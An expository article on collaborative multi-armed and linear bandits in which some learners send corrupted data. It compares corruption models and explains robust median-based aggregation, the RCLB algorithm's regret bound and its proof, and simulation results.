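# Whether learners still gain from sharing data when some of them are adversarial

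## Regret, and what learners gain by sharing data

In collaborative bandit learning, several learners face the same repeated choice and pool what they observe. A learner, often called an "agent" in papers, is any participant that repeatedly chooses an action, sees a reward and may share what it saw. It can be a person, a hospital running a trial, a robot or a program. Sharing lets each learner learn from the others' trials, but it also lets a dishonest one mislead them. Honest learners follow the agreed method and report truthfully, while corrupted ones may send anything. The central question is whether honest learners still do better by sharing than by learning alone when some of the others are corrupted. Researchers answer it in terms of regret, the reward a learner loses because it did not know the best action from the start.

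### The bandit problem

*Collaborative Linear Bandits with Adversarial Agents* (Mitra, Adibi and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of people who try restaurants and write reviews for a recommendation site. Suppose a town has K new restaurants and a diner eats out on T evenings. Each restaurant has a fixed but unknown average quality. A single meal is only a noisy sign of that quality, since a good kitchen has bad nights, and the diner learns nothing from it about the other restaurants.

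This is a bandit problem. The restaurants are the arms, the evenings are the rounds, and the enjoyment of a meal is the reward. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, traces the name to a gambler facing a row of slot machines, or one-armed bandits, that look alike but pay out differently. The same model fits a doctor choosing among treatments and a news site choosing which headline to show.

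A diner who always returns to the first restaurant he liked may never find a better one, but if he keeps sampling, he wastes evenings at places he already has reason to avoid. Trying arms to learn about them is exploration, and choosing the arm that looks best so far is exploitation. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) explains that the two conflict because the learner's choices determine which rewards it sees.

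Regret puts a number on the loss. If μ* is the average reward of the best arm and μ(a_t) the average reward of the arm chosen in round t, then

R(T) = μ*·T − [μ(a_1) + μ(a_2) + … + μ(a_T)].

If the best restaurant averages 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1 and another averages 0.7, the gap between them, written Δ, is 0.1. Thirty evenings at the second restaurant therefore add 3 to the regret. Regret is calculated from averages, so a lucky meal at a bad restaurant does not reduce it.

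### What a lone learner can achieve

How fast regret grows depends on how fast averages become reliable. An average of n observations is typically off from the truth by the spread of a single observation divided by √n, a quantity called the standard error. If single ratings vary by about 1 point, the average of 100 ratings is off by about 0.1, and halving that error takes 400.

Slivkins derives the regret of a lone learner from this fact. The diner alternates between two restaurants, keeps a margin of error around each average, and drops the worse restaurant once the margins no longer overlap. If they still overlap after t evenings, the gap is at most about 1/√t, because a larger gap would already have separated them. The regret up to then is at most the gap times the number of evenings, or about t × 1/√t = √t. Regret over all T evenings therefore never exceeds about √T, ignoring constants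 and logarithms. With K restaurants, the bound is √(KT). A cruder method, in which the diner fixes the number of trial meals in advance and then commits to one restaurant, can guarantee only about T^(2/3). Over 10,000 evenings at two restaurants, that is roughly 460, compared with 100 for the first method.

Both figures are upper bounds, meaning regrets that the given method exceeds only with tiny probability. A lower bound is a regret that no method in a stated class can beat in the worst case. For a lone learner with K arms, both bounds are √(KT) up to a constant factor, so a new method could improve the worst-case regret only by a constant factor.

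With a thousand restaurants, √(KT) is very large, but restaurants resemble one another, so a meal at one Thai restaurant carries information about the others. A linear bandit models this resemblance. It describes each arm with d numbers (price, spiciness, distance and so on), and an unknown vector θ, also of d numbers, gives the weight of each feature. The average reward of an arm a is the inner product ⟨θ, a⟩, the sum of its features multiplied by their weights. For a finite list of arms, Mitra and colleagues give the regret of the best lone learner as about √(dT), with the number of arms entering only through a logarithm. With five features, a thousand restaurants and 10,000 evenings, √(dT) is about 220, while √(KT) is about 3,200. (When the arms form a continuum, the usual bound is d√T, which is why some papers have a larger power of d.) The ordinary bandit is the special case in which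 every arm has its own dimension.

### Why honest pooling divides regret by √M

Now suppose M people with the same tastes eat out every evening and post every rating truthfully. The following argument leaves out constants and logarithms.

1. After t rounds a lone learner has t observations. If it spreads them well over the arms, it can estimate every arm's average to within about √(d/t).
2. It drops every arm that looks worse than the best by more than this margin. Whatever it still plays costs at most about √(d/t) in that round.
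3. Adding these costs from round 1 to round T gives about √(dT), since 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√T is about 2√T.
4. When M learners share everything, each of them has Mt observations after t rounds. The margin shrinks to √(d/(Mt)), and the same sum gives about √(dT/M) for each learner.

When T = 10,000 and d = 1, a lone learner has a regret of about 100, while each member of an honest team of 100 has a regret of about 10. The team has a hundred times as much data, but each member's regret is only ten times lower because error falls with the square root of the number of observations.

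No scheme can do better in the worst case. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Distributed Bandit Learning* that one learner with MT rounds could simulate any team of M learners with T rounds each by playing all their parts in turn. The team's total regret therefore cannot fall below the best regret of a single learner over MT rounds, about √(dMT). Dividing by M gives √(dT/M) per learner again. Amani, Lattimore and György (2022) reach the same order of total regret in *Distributed Contextual Linear Bandits with Minimax Optimal Communication Cost*, for a version where the arms' features change from round to round.

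Learners must communicate to get this gain, but they need to send surprisingly few numbers. If every learner sends every observation to every other, they send on the order of M²T numbers, or 100 million in the example. Wang and colleagues get the same order of regret for the K-armed problem with about M log(MK) numbers, which does not grow with T. Their learners first discard the worst arms separately, then divide the remaining arms among themselves. If learners send fewer than a fixed fraction of M numbers, total regret is again of order M√(KT), as it is without communication.

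The gain from sharing also depends on the learners having a common problem. If one reviewer loves chillies and another cannot eat them, their ratings estimate different things. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the optimal regret of collaborative personalized linear bandits* that the advantage of sharing shrinks as the learners' unknown vectors spread apart, and disappears with enough rounds.

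### Worst cases and gaps

The figures of 100 and 10 are worst-case bounds, which hold however close together the arms are. A gap-dependent bound uses the actual difference between arms, Δ, and is often much smaller. For two arms, Slivkins derives a regret of about (log T)/Δ for a lone learner, because the learner needs roughly (log T)/Δ² trials to rule out the worse arm and each trial adds Δ to the regret. For teams, *Collaborating in Multi-Armed Bandits with Strategic Agents* (Barnea, Schlisselberg and Mansour, 2026) obtains about (log T)/(MΔ) per learner. Some methods add a term of order K, because when everyone tries the same arm at the same time, each learner has to try every arm at least once.

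A very small gap is harmless for another reason. Someone who picks the worse restaurant every single time loses only ΔT. Regret is thus roughly the smaller of ΔT and 1/Δ for a lone learner, and the smaller of ΔT and 1/(MΔ) for a team member, again without constants, logarithms or the cost of first looks. For two arms, T = 10,000 and M = 100:

| Gap Δ | Regret alone | Regret of each team member |
|---|---|---|
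| 0.1 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 10 |

The lone learner's regret is largest when the gap is 0.01, and the team's when it is 0.001, so the factor of √M compares regret on two different problems. On a given problem, sharing may help by a factor of up to M, or hardly at all. Worst-case and gap-dependent results can therefore suggest rather different benefits from collaboration, and a fair comparison uses only one kind of result.

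### Group regret, individual regret and net benefit

Papers also differ in whose regret they count. Group regret adds up the regrets of all honest learners, and it grows with team size even when every member gains from sharing. In the running example, 100 diners who ignore one another have a group regret of about 10,000, and 100 who share have about 1,000. Dividing group regret by the number of learners gives the average, which may not match any individual learner's regret.

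Barnea and colleagues construct a case where sharing data lowers a team's average regret but leaves one member worse off. Suppose a lone learner's regret is 100, and a method for a team of 100 picks one member at random to explore. That member ends with a regret of 200 and the others with about 2 each. The average is about 4, but the chosen member would have had half the regret learning alone.

A learner can always stop sharing and learn alone, just as a diner can stop reading reviews, so the natural way to judge collaboration is to compare it with learning alone. Sharing has a net benefit for a learner if it lowers that learner's regret. In the linear bandit, a lone learner's regret is about √(dT). To prove a net benefit in the worst case, the upper bound on regret with sharing must be below the lower bound on regret alone. Most published bounds leave out constants, so this comparison is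 more convincing for a team of 100, where sharing is predicted to cut regret by a factor of 10, than for a team of four, where the factor is 2.

In Barnea and colleagues' method, each learner makes this comparison in every round, weighing the expected reward of staying in the group against that of learning alone. Their learners are selfish but not corrupted. They may want to free-ride, benefiting from the others' exploration without doing any themselves, and they may withhold data. They cannot invent a reward, because the model assumes that others can verify every reported action and reward, for instance through a signature from the environment, which restaurant reviews lack.

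### What one false report can do

Suppose 100 people rate the same restaurant on a site that accepts any number, and honest ratings vary by about 1 point around a true value of 7. If everyone is honest, the standard error of the mean is 0.1. If one person enters 1,000, the mean jumps to about 17. Kamath (2024) notes in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* that altering a single observation can shift the mean by any amount. Restricting ratings to 0–10 limits the damage, but ten false zeros among the 100 ratings still pull the mean down to 6.3, seven standard errors below the true value.

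The median, the middle value when the reports are sorted, changes much less. A single entry of 1,000 shifts the middle by half a place in the ranking, or about a hundredth of a point. Ten such entries would raise the mean above 100 but the median only to about 7.1. A trimmed mean discards a fixed share of the highest and lowest reports and averages the rest. If the site trims ten reports from each end, it removes all ten false ones, along with the ten lowest honest ones, and the result is about 7.2. A false report survives trimming only if it is close to the honest ones, and then it does little harm. Combining reports by such rules is called robust aggregation, and methods that tolerate corrupted learners rely on it.

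Robust aggregation limits the damage but doesn't remove it. Suppose a fraction α of reporters is corrupted and may report anything. If the honest reports are bell-shaped with a spread of 1 and α is below one third, Kamath gives the error of the median of n reports as at most about 1/√n + α. The first term is the ordinary standard error, which shrinks toward zero as n grows. The second term stays the same as n grows if the share of liars is fixed. Both terms scale with the spread of the honest reports, so lies can shift the median less when each honest person reports an average over many meals. In regret bounds, the second term reappears as an additive corruption term, which is zero when nobody lies.

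When a learner joins a team, pooling data reduces the noise in its estimates, by a factor of √M if everyone is honest, but also exposes it to false data that it would not have encountered alone. Whether the learner gains by joining depends on which effect is larger.

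## Three meanings of corruption and why they differ in cost

Suppose that 100 diners each post one rating an evening for 10,000 evenings, and that a tenth of the million ratings are false. The false ratings might all come from ten accounts that post only false ratings, they might be scattered at random over all 100 accounts, or an attacker might falsify every rating on the first 1,000 evenings. Ignoring constants, the first pattern adds about 10 to an honest diner's regret, while either of the others can add about 1,000. Papers use the word "corruption" for all three, so two bounds may differ widely only because they apply to different patterns.

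### A budget on total alteration

Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme introduced the budget model in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (2018). An adversary may alter the rewards that learners observe, up to a total amount C over the whole run. Gupta, Koren and Talwar, in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2019), describe each round as follows:

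1. Every arm draws a reward between 0 and 1.
2. The adversary looks at these rewards and may replace any of them.
3. The learner picks an arm and sees only that arm's reward, altered or not.

Each round uses up budget equal to the largest alteration made to any arm, even if the learner picks a different one. For a team, Hu, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Robust Decentralized Multi-armed Bandits*, add up these amounts over all learners as well as all rounds:

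C = Σ_i Σ_t max_a |r̃_{i,t}(a) − r_{i,t}(a)|,

where r_{i,t}(a) is the true reward of arm a for learner i in round t and r̃_{i,t}(a) is the altered one. The adversary may spend everything on one learner or spread it over all of them, and the learners do not know C. Regret still counts true rewards. A diner who enjoyed his meal loses nothing when the site records the wrong rating, but he does lose when wrong ratings send him to a worse restaurant.

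A loss of order C is unavoidable. Suppose one restaurant always deserves a 1 and another always deserves a 0, and the adversary turns every rating into a 0. This uses one unit of budget per diner per evening, so with C = 100,000 the adversary can hide the difference from 100 diners for 1,000 evenings. Whatever method the diners use, one of the two ways to assign the qualities makes them spend, on average, at least half of those evenings at the bad restaurant, so each loses at least 500. Pooling cannot help, because nobody has informative data to share. The loss is therefore of order C for a lone learner, and of order C/M for each member of a team of M when C covers the whole team.

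The order of moves also matters. In the protocol above, the adversary must act before the learner picks an arm. *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (2024) distinguishes this adversary from a stronger one, who sees the chosen arm before acting. Most earlier work on the stronger adversary was about designing attacks that force linear regret, rather than defences against them.

### Learners who lie for the whole run

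In the corrupted-fraction model, a fixed share α of the M learners is corrupted throughout. Mitra and colleagues assume that these learners know everything about the system and can send any message in any round. The honest learners know that α is below one half, but not which learners are corrupted. Computer scientists call the corrupted learners Byzantine, a term for system components that may fail in arbitrary ways. Hu and colleagues describe these learners as acting as if they had an infinite corruption budget.

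Unlimited lies do not necessarily do more harm than limited ones, because the honest majority still supplies clean data in every round, whereas an adversary with a budget may corrupt everyone's data at once. Mitra and colleagues prove that, for methods that give every learner the same action, the unavoidable added regret from unlimited lies is only of order α√T for each honest learner. With α = 0.1 and T = 10,000, α√T is 10.

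### Observations corrupted by the flip of a coin

Corruption may also affect single observations. *Bandits Corrupted by Nature* (Basu, Maillard and Mathieu, 2022) describes a beekeeper who tests treatments against varroa mites by counting the dead mites each one produces. She counts by hand and makes mistakes. With an average of 100 dead mites a week, a simple random model predicts a standard deviation of about 10, but the published counts cited in the paper have a standard deviation of more than 200. Any count may be wrong, not just those from a particular hive or helper.

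Basu and colleagues model this by corrupting the reward in each round with probability η, independently of the past. When the reward is corrupted, the learner sees a number drawn from some arbitrary distribution instead of the true reward. *Corruption-Tolerant Bandit Learning* (Kapoor, Patel and Kar, 2019) studied a version with bounded corruption and proved a lower bound of order ηT, which Mitra and colleagues contrast with their own result.

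In an example of the bound, restaurant A pleases half of its diners, and restaurant B pleases either 5 in 9 or 4 in 9. Each diner posts a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and with probability 0.1, an adversary replaces it.

- If B is the better restaurant, the adversary posts only thumbs down for it. The share of thumbs up is then 0.9 × 5/9 = 0.5.
- If B is the worse restaurant, the adversary posts only thumbs up. The share is then 0.9 × 4/9 + 0.1 = 0.5.
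- For A, the adversary posts either at random, so its share stays at 0.5.

In both cases, half of each restaurant's ratings are thumbs up, so a diner can't tell which is better no matter how many ratings he sees. In at least one of the cases, he spends on average at least half of his evenings at the worse restaurant and loses 1/18 on each of them. Over 10,000 evenings, his expected loss is at least about 278. The same construction gives a loss of at least ηT/4 for any η below one half.

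Regret is sublinear when it grows more slowly than T, so the average loss per round shrinks to zero. A loss of ηT/4 is not sublinear, because the average never falls below η/4. Adding diners does not reduce the loss if the same coin flips affect their ratings, because a thousand people looking at two identical records learn no more than one person would.

The bound is a worst case over gaps, however. Agrawal, Mathieu and colleagues (2023), in *CRIMED*, work out which gaps an adversary can hide when rewards follow a bell curve with a spread of 1. The adversary can make two arms look identical if their averages differ by no more than 2Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1−η))), where Φ⁻¹ converts a share of the bell curve into a distance from its centre. This is about 0.28 for η = 0.1, and about 2.5η for small η. If every gap is larger, their method has a regret of order log T, provided it is given η. A bee-keeper choosing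 between a very good treatment and a useless one can therefore tolerate many counting errors.

The table below compares the costs for M = 100 and T = 10,000 when one rating in ten is false, which makes the budget C = 100,000 across the team.

| Model | Limit on the adversary | Unavoidable cost per learner | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | Total alteration C, to anyone's rewards | C/M (C for a lone learner) | 1,000 |
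| Corrupted fraction | A fixed share α of learners | α√T | 10 |
| Coin flips | Each observation with probability η | ηT | 1,000 |

### Why permanent liars are cheap

The difference between α√T and ηT arises because averaging reduces the noise in honest learners' reports. Suppose that single rewards have a spread of 1, and that all M learners have tried the same arm n times and each reports its average to a server, which takes the median.

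1. The honest averages lie around the true value with a spread of 1/√n.
2. With M = 100 and α = 0.1, the ten liars do most damage by all reporting enormous values. The middle of the full list is then about the 50th of the 90 honest reports, counted from below, rather than the 45th.
3. On a bell curve, that report lies about 0.14 spreads above the centre. The liars have therefore shifted the median by 0.14/√n, which is 0.014 after 100 trials and 0.0014 after 10,000.
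4. For other small values of α the shift is about 1.25α/√n. If a learner's loss in round t is of order α/√t, its total loss over T rounds is of order α√T.

The liars can report anything, but they cannot change the honest averages, which get closer to the truth as ratings accumulate. With coin flips, every learner's own record contains false observations. If the server takes the median of all the individual ratings, 10% false ones shift it by 0.14 times the spread of a single rating, and that spread is still 1 after a million ratings. (Agrawal and colleagues' threshold of 0.28 is twice this figure because the adversary can push one arm up and the other down.) Taking the median of each account's average doesn't help either. If ratings run from 0 to 1, corruption can shift every account's average in the same direction by an amount of order η, which shifts the median too. A loss of order η per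 round adds up to order ηT over T rounds.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Online and Offline Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, attribute the advantage to knowing which source sent each observation. If a share α of M sources is adversarial and each source sends n observations, the best possible error is about (1/√n)(α + 1/√M), up to logarithms. If there are instead M single observations and a share α of them is false, the best possible error is about α + 1/√M. A site that stores ratings without account names therefore loses the extra accuracy, even if the false ratings always come from the same accounts.

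The n in this formula is roughly the number of observations that most sources have. Chen and colleagues prove that a few honest learners with vast amounts of data cannot reduce the error much, because the server cannot tell them from liars who claim to have as much. Their method therefore treats the 2αM largest reported counts as equal to the next largest.

The same effect appears when machine-learning models are trained on many computers, where each worker sends a proposed correction to the model in every round. According to *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (Dorfman, Yehya and Levy, 2024), corrupted workers can keep their messages within the range of honest noise, so the bias they introduce can't be distinguished from that noise. Methods that use only the current round's messages may therefore never converge. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020) instead has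 each worker send a running average of its recent corrections. Independent honest errors then partly cancel, while false corrections repeated in the same direction add up and become easy to detect.

### Learning from untrusted batches

Statisticians have studied a version of this problem in which the learner doesn't choose actions. *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (Qiao and Valiant, 2017) gives the example of a phone company that wants to learn which words people mean when they make a given typing error. One person types too little for the company to learn this, so it has to combine data from millions of people, some of whom may try to sabotage the suggested corrections. The paper mentions an earlier sabotage campaign that made George W. Bush's biography the top search result for "miserable failure".

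In one model, each source supplies a batch of n samples, and a share α of the batches may contain anything. If the honest sources all draw from the same distribution and α is small (the proof requires less than 1 in 900), a learner can recover that distribution with an error of order α/√n. No method can do better by more than a constant factor, even with infinitely many batches.

For intuition, suppose two coins have chances of heads that differ by a small amount δ. A single toss distinguishes them by about δ, and a batch of n tosses by about δ√n, because the expected number of heads differs by δn while chance variation is only about √n. An adversary who controls a share α of the batches can hide a difference of about α, so the coins can be made indistinguishable only if δ√n is below α. The largest error the adversary can cause is therefore about α/√n.

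Honest sources can also differ. People with wider fingers, for example, make different typing errors, and Qiao and Valiant show that such differences add an error that larger batches cannot remove. *Learning Structured Distributions From Untrusted Batches* (2020) likewise describes crowdsourcing as small batches from users who may differ slightly. Applying α/√n to the diners therefore assumes that honest people have the same tastes. It also covers only estimation error. A bandit learner must still decide which arms to try, and its regret depends on those decisions as well as on its estimation error.

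### Four hard cases

Real attacks do not always fit one model. Suppose a burst of spam puts one false rating on every account on the same night. In the budget model the harm is minor, about 1 per diner, since C is at most 100 for 100 diners. In the corrupted-fraction model, if an account counts as corrupted once it has sent anything false, then α = 1 and no guarantee applies. The spam still does little harm if ratings are between 0 and 1, because one false entry moves an average of n ratings by at most 1/n, which is less than the honest noise of 1/√n. But if the site accepts any number, an entry of a billion on each account ruins every average, and therefore the median of those averages.

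For one reviewer who always lies, the comparison is reversed. Here α = 0.01 and the additive term is about 1, while each member of an honest team of 100 has a regret of about 10. The same reviewer may use up one unit of budget every evening, which gives C = 10,000 and an added regret per diner of C/M = 100. A diner would lose as much by learning alone, so the budget bound by itself gives no reason to share.

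An attacker who takes over different accounts each day can do much more damage than ten permanent liars. If he captures each account independently with probability 0.1 every day, about ten of the 100 accounts lie on any given day. But a tenth of every account's record is false, exactly as in the coin-flip model, and the cost can be of order ηT. Long records protect against permanent liars but help less here, because an account's average still includes the attacker's entries after the owner regains control.

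How often the liars change therefore matters. Dorfman and colleagues cite an earlier proof that distributed training cannot converge when the corrupted workers change identity in every round. Their own method, which relies mostly on short stretches of history, converges nearly as fast as it would with permanent liars if changes occur in at most about √T of the T rounds, or about 100 rounds in 10,000. This result concerns training, not regret, so it suggests but does not prove what would happen in a bandit problem.

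It also matters whether some learners are never attacked. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Linear Bandits* (Jadbabaie, Li and colleagues, 2022) lets an attacker strike different learners at different times, but requires that α, the share of learners attacked at least once, be no more than half. An attacker who rotates among the same 40 of 100 learners meets this condition with α = 0.4, but one who rotates among all 100 does not, even if he controls only one at a time.

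The last case is an honest learner with a broken sensor, such as a diner who has lost his sense of smell and posts meaningless ratings in good faith. To the rest of the team he is as bad as a liar, and he counts towards α. Models differ on whether his own regret counts. Hu and colleagues include every learner's regret under a corruption budget, but only the normal learners' regret when some are Byzantine, so a bound for the Byzantine case does not cover his.

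Yet he may gain more from sharing than anyone else. Alone, he might never find the best restaurant, and his regret would then grow in proportion to T, but he can follow the others' verdict as easily as a healthy diner can. Jadbabaie and colleagues prove a related result for learners who are attacked only some of the time. Without communication, the team's total regret can be of order αMT, even counting only the rounds in which a learner is not under attack, so these learners cannot rely on a regret of √T by working alone.

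### Corrupted learners and free-riders

A learner can also harm a team by free-riding, without sending anything false. If ten diners out of 100 read every review but post nothing, the remaining 90 have less data and their regret rises from about 10 to 10.5, whereas ten permanent liars would raise it by about 10.

Free-riding is more serious when it spreads, and it can spread because it benefits the free-rider. Barnea and colleagues cite a proof that a free-rider's regret need not grow with T. They also describe an equilibrium in which one learner explores and broadcasts its results, all the others contribute nothing, and no learner can do better by changing its strategy alone.

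Their remedy, a mechanism called CAOS, shares data only with learners who do their share of the exploration. In each round the active learners first reveal which arms they played. Those who played their assigned arms then exchange rewards and forward everything they receive, while anyone who deviated gets nothing more. Arms are revealed before rewards because a learner that received the rewards first could skip its own exploration, collect the others' data and leave. With this mechanism, no learner gains by deviating alone, and regret can be of order √(KT/M), as in a fully honest team.

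The threat of exclusion deters only a learner who wants the data. If rewards were not verifiable, a saboteur could play his assigned arm and report a false reward. Medians cannot make up for the observations a free-rider withholds. So what a participant can send matters more than his motive. A restaurant owner who posts fake reviews to attract customers is as self-interested as any free-rider, but diners have to treat him as a corrupted learner.

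## Learning with a corrupted minority: medians and wider confidence intervals

A team that knows some of its members are lying, but not which ones, can still learn from the honest majority. Mitra and colleagues do this with Robust Collaborative Phased Elimination for Linear Bandits (RCLB). It works like the lone diner's method of dropping a restaurant once the margins of error no longer overlap, except that a central server combines the learners' reports by taking medians and widens the margins of error to allow for lies.

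### One phase of the algorithm

All M learners face the same linear bandit, with K arms and an unknown vector θ of d weights. Each reward has bell-shaped noise with a spread of 1. The server divides the run into phases. In phase ℓ, it tries to estimate every arm's average reward to within ε = 2^(−ℓ), so the target error halves with each phase. Each phase has five steps.

1. The server decides how often the team should try each remaining arm. The total is about d/ε² trials.
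2. It divides these trials equally. Every learner gets the same list of arms and makes 1/M of the trials of each, rounded up.
3. Each honest learner carries out its trials, fits the d weights to the rewards by least squares, and sends the server its estimate of θ. Corrupted learners may send any vector they like.
4. For each remaining arm, the server works out the reward that each learner's estimate predicts and takes the median of the M predictions.
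5. The server drops every arm whose median is more than 2γ below the highest median, where γ = c(1 + α√M)ε and c is a constant. The next phase starts with the arms that are left.

The server chooses the trials using a statistical technique called optimal experimental design. Suppose restaurants differ only in price and spiciness. If the team tries two cheap, mild restaurants, it learns little about how much price matters and still predicts poorly for an expensive one. It learns more by trying restaurants that differ. The server therefore looks for the mix of trials that makes the least certain prediction as certain as possible.

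Let π(a) be the share of trials that go to arm a, and let V be the sum of π(a)·aaᵀ over the arms. After n trials, the predicted reward of an arm b has variance bᵀV⁻¹b/n. By the Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem, the best mix makes the largest value of bᵀV⁻¹b equal to d, the number of features, and needs at most d(d+1)/2 arms. With five features, the team could limit its trials to 15 restaurants, even in a town with a thousand, and predict the quality of the rest. In practice the server uses an approximate solution, which is quicker to compute and at most doubles the variance.

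RCLB gives every learner the same list of arms, so the server has M reports on each arm, most of them honest. Wang and colleagues' method for honest teams avoids this duplication by dividing the arms among the learners. But if only one learner tries an arm and lies about the result, the server has no other report to compare it with.

The learners need to communicate only once per phase. With 100 diners, five features and 10,000 evenings, the run lasts about nine phases, ignoring constants and logarithms, and each diner sends five numbers per phase.

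### How wide the interval must be

Suppose ten of these 100 diners are liars. In phase 5, the target ε is 1/32, or about 0.031. The team makes 5 × 32² = 5,120 trials, or about 51 meals per diner. A single diner can then predict a restaurant's quality only to within √(5/51), or about 0.31. This is ten times the target because he has only a hundredth of the data. In general, with M diners, the honest predictions have a spread of about √M·ε.

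The median of the 100 predictions has an error from noise and an error from lies. The noise error is the spread divided by √M, which is ε, or 0.031 here. The error from lies is about α times the spread, which is α√M·ε, also 0.031 here. Their sum is (1 + α√M)ε.

The earlier estimate, that lies shift the median by about 1.25α times the spread, is for the case where all liars report enormous values. *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* (2017) proves that, for small α, no other lies can shift the median of bell-shaped data noticeably further, even if the liars see the honest data before choosing what to report.

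The allowance for lies grows with the size of the team because ε is a target for the whole team. A larger team reaches it with fewer trials per learner, so each learner's own estimate is noisier. If each learner instead makes a fixed number of trials, the error from noise shrinks as M grows, but the error from lies doesn't depend on M.

If the interval is too narrow, liars can get the best arm dropped. In the example, ten liars can push the median for the best restaurant down by about 0.044 and the median for a rival up by the same amount. A rival that is really 0.02 worse then appears 0.068 better. A server that allows only for noise drops any arm that trails by more than 2 × 0.031 = 0.062, so it discards the best restaurant. RCLB never brings back a dropped arm, so the diners lose at least 0.02 on every later evening, or about 200 over the run. The loss from learning alone would be about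 √(dT), or 220, and in a longer run the loss from the mistake would grow in proportion to T.

A very wide confidence interval keeps the server from dropping the best arm, but it also delays dropping bad ones. The server can drop an arm only when its gap from the best arm is clearly larger than the margin, so tripling the margin lets the team keep playing arms that are up to three times as bad.

### Why the server needs to know α

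RCLB takes α, the fraction of learners who are lying, as an input because the server needs it to compute γ, though not to compute a median. An upper bound on α also works, but it loosens the bound on regret. If the server allows for 40 liars among 100 learners when there are only ten, the factor (1 + α√M) is 5 instead of 2, and the regret bound is 2.5 times as large. If the server allows for too few liars, the guarantee no longer holds.

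Mitra and colleagues did not know how to get an equally good bound without any limit on α. For a single learner facing a corruption budget C, *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (2020) had already addressed the similar problem of not knowing C. It also uses phased elimination with wider intervals, and the extra width depends on C. When C is unknown, the learner works through a preset sequence of guesses. A wrong guess may lead it to drop the best arm, but only when the best remaining arm is good enough to keep the regret under control.

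### Why the server does not estimate θ first

Robust estimation is much harder for vectors than for single numbers, which is a problem if the server combines the learners' vectors into one robust estimate of θ and uses that to predict every arm's reward. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, explain that the median of each coordinate can be off by about α in every coordinate at once, which gives an error vector of length about α√d. The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the reports, can be just as far off. The Tukey median takes account of every direction and avoids the factor of √d, but computing it is NP-hard in general. Removing the liars first doesn't solve this either, because in many dimensions false reports can shift the mean a great deal without any one of them looking unusual.

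Better estimators exist, and one that Mitra and colleagues use elsewhere in the paper has an error of about √(d/M) + α, up to logarithms. Here √d multiplies only the noise term, 1/√M. Even without adversaries, the average of M vectors has an error of length √(d/M), because it is slightly wrong in each of d directions. The error along any one direction chosen in advance is only about 1/√M, but the estimator's guarantee bounds only the total length, so a proof based on it must allow for the whole error pointing along the arm in question.

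When d = M = 100, the noise part of the bound is √(d/M) = 1 instead of 1/√M = 0.1, so a team of 100 has no better guarantee than a lone learner.

The server could also ask for the raw rewards, take the median for each arm that the team tried, and fit θ to these medians. This can also introduce a factor of √d, because the errors left in the medians need not be independent. They are therefore not guaranteed to cancel when the server combines the medians into a prediction for another arm.

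RCLB avoids the problem because the server needs only one number per arm, rather than θ, to decide which arms to drop. Each learner's estimate gives a prediction of that number. The server therefore solves K one-dimensional problems, for which the ordinary median works well. Solving K problems instead of one adds only a logarithm to the bound.

### The theorem and its proof

For any α below one half, Mitra and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the regret of each honest learner is at most of order

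(α + 1/√M)·√(dT),

ignoring logarithms. With d = 1, T = 10,000, M = 100 and α = 0.1, this is 20, compared with 10 for a fully honest team and 100 for a learner on its own. With 10,000 learners instead of 100 it is still 11, because only the noise part shrinks as the team grows. The α√T part stays, as the lower bound mentioned earlier requires. The bound holds for each honest learner and not just for the average, since all of them carry out the same trials.

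The proof has four steps.

1. **The medians are accurate.** An honest learner's prediction for an arm follows a bell curve centred on the arm's true average. The median of all M predictions is therefore within γ of the truth, with high probability for every remaining arm in every phase.
2. **The best arm survives.** To drop it, the server would have to find another arm whose median is more than 2γ higher. Since the other arm's true average is lower, one of the two medians would have to be off by more than γ, which step 1 rules out.
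3. **Bad arms disappear.** If an arm survives a phase, its median is at most 2γ below that of the best arm. Each median may be off by γ, so the arm's true gap is at most 4γ. Because γ halves from one phase to the next, every arm that the team plays in a phase has a gap of at most eight times that phase's γ.
4. **The costs add up to the bound.** In a phase with precision ε, each learner makes about d/(Mε²) trials, each of which costs at most about (1 + α√M)ε. The phase therefore costs about (1 + α√M)d/(Mε). This doubles from phase to phase, so the last phase dominates the sum. A learner has only T rounds, so d/(Mε²) cannot exceed T, and 1/ε is at most √(MT/d). Substituting this gives (1 + α√M)√(dT/M), which equals (α + 1/√M)√(dT).

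The theorem assumes that T is at least Md, which is 500 rounds for 100 learners and five features. In the early phases, a learner's share of an arm's trials may be less than one, but the learner still has to try the arm once. The assumption keeps the regret added by this rounding below the main bound.

The guarantee also gets weaker as α approaches one half. If honest reports follow a bell curve and the liars all report enormous values, the median shifts by 0.14 standard deviations when α = 0.1, about 0.97 when α = 0.4, and about 2.1 when α = 0.49. The order of the bound doesn't reflect this growth, so the bound describes a team with a few liars better than one in which nearly half are lying.

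### Simulations

Mitra and colleagues tested RCLB on an artificial problem with 50 arms and five features. They drew each feature of each arm at random between −1/√5 and 1/√5, and set every entry of θ to 1/√5. In the main attack, the corrupted learners try to make good arms look bad and bad arms look good. Each corrupted learner subtracts 5 from any reward above 60% of the best arm's average and adds 5 to any other reward. It then fits its estimate of θ to the altered rewards and sends that estimate to the server.

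The experiments compared RCLB with an ordinary version that takes the mean of the reports and doesn't widen the intervals. The ordinary version's regret was sublinear without liars but grew linearly with α = 0.1. RCLB's regret stayed sublinear, and with a small share of liars it was close to the ordinary version's regret without liars.

They also varied the number of learners, M, and the share who were adversarial, α. With α = 0.1, regret fell as M rose from 20 to 40, 60 and 80. With M = 100, regret rose as α rose from 0.05 to 0.1, 0.15 and 0.25. Both trends agree with the theorem, in which the factor α + 1/√M falls from 0.32 to 0.21 in the first case and rises from 0.15 to 0.35 in the second.

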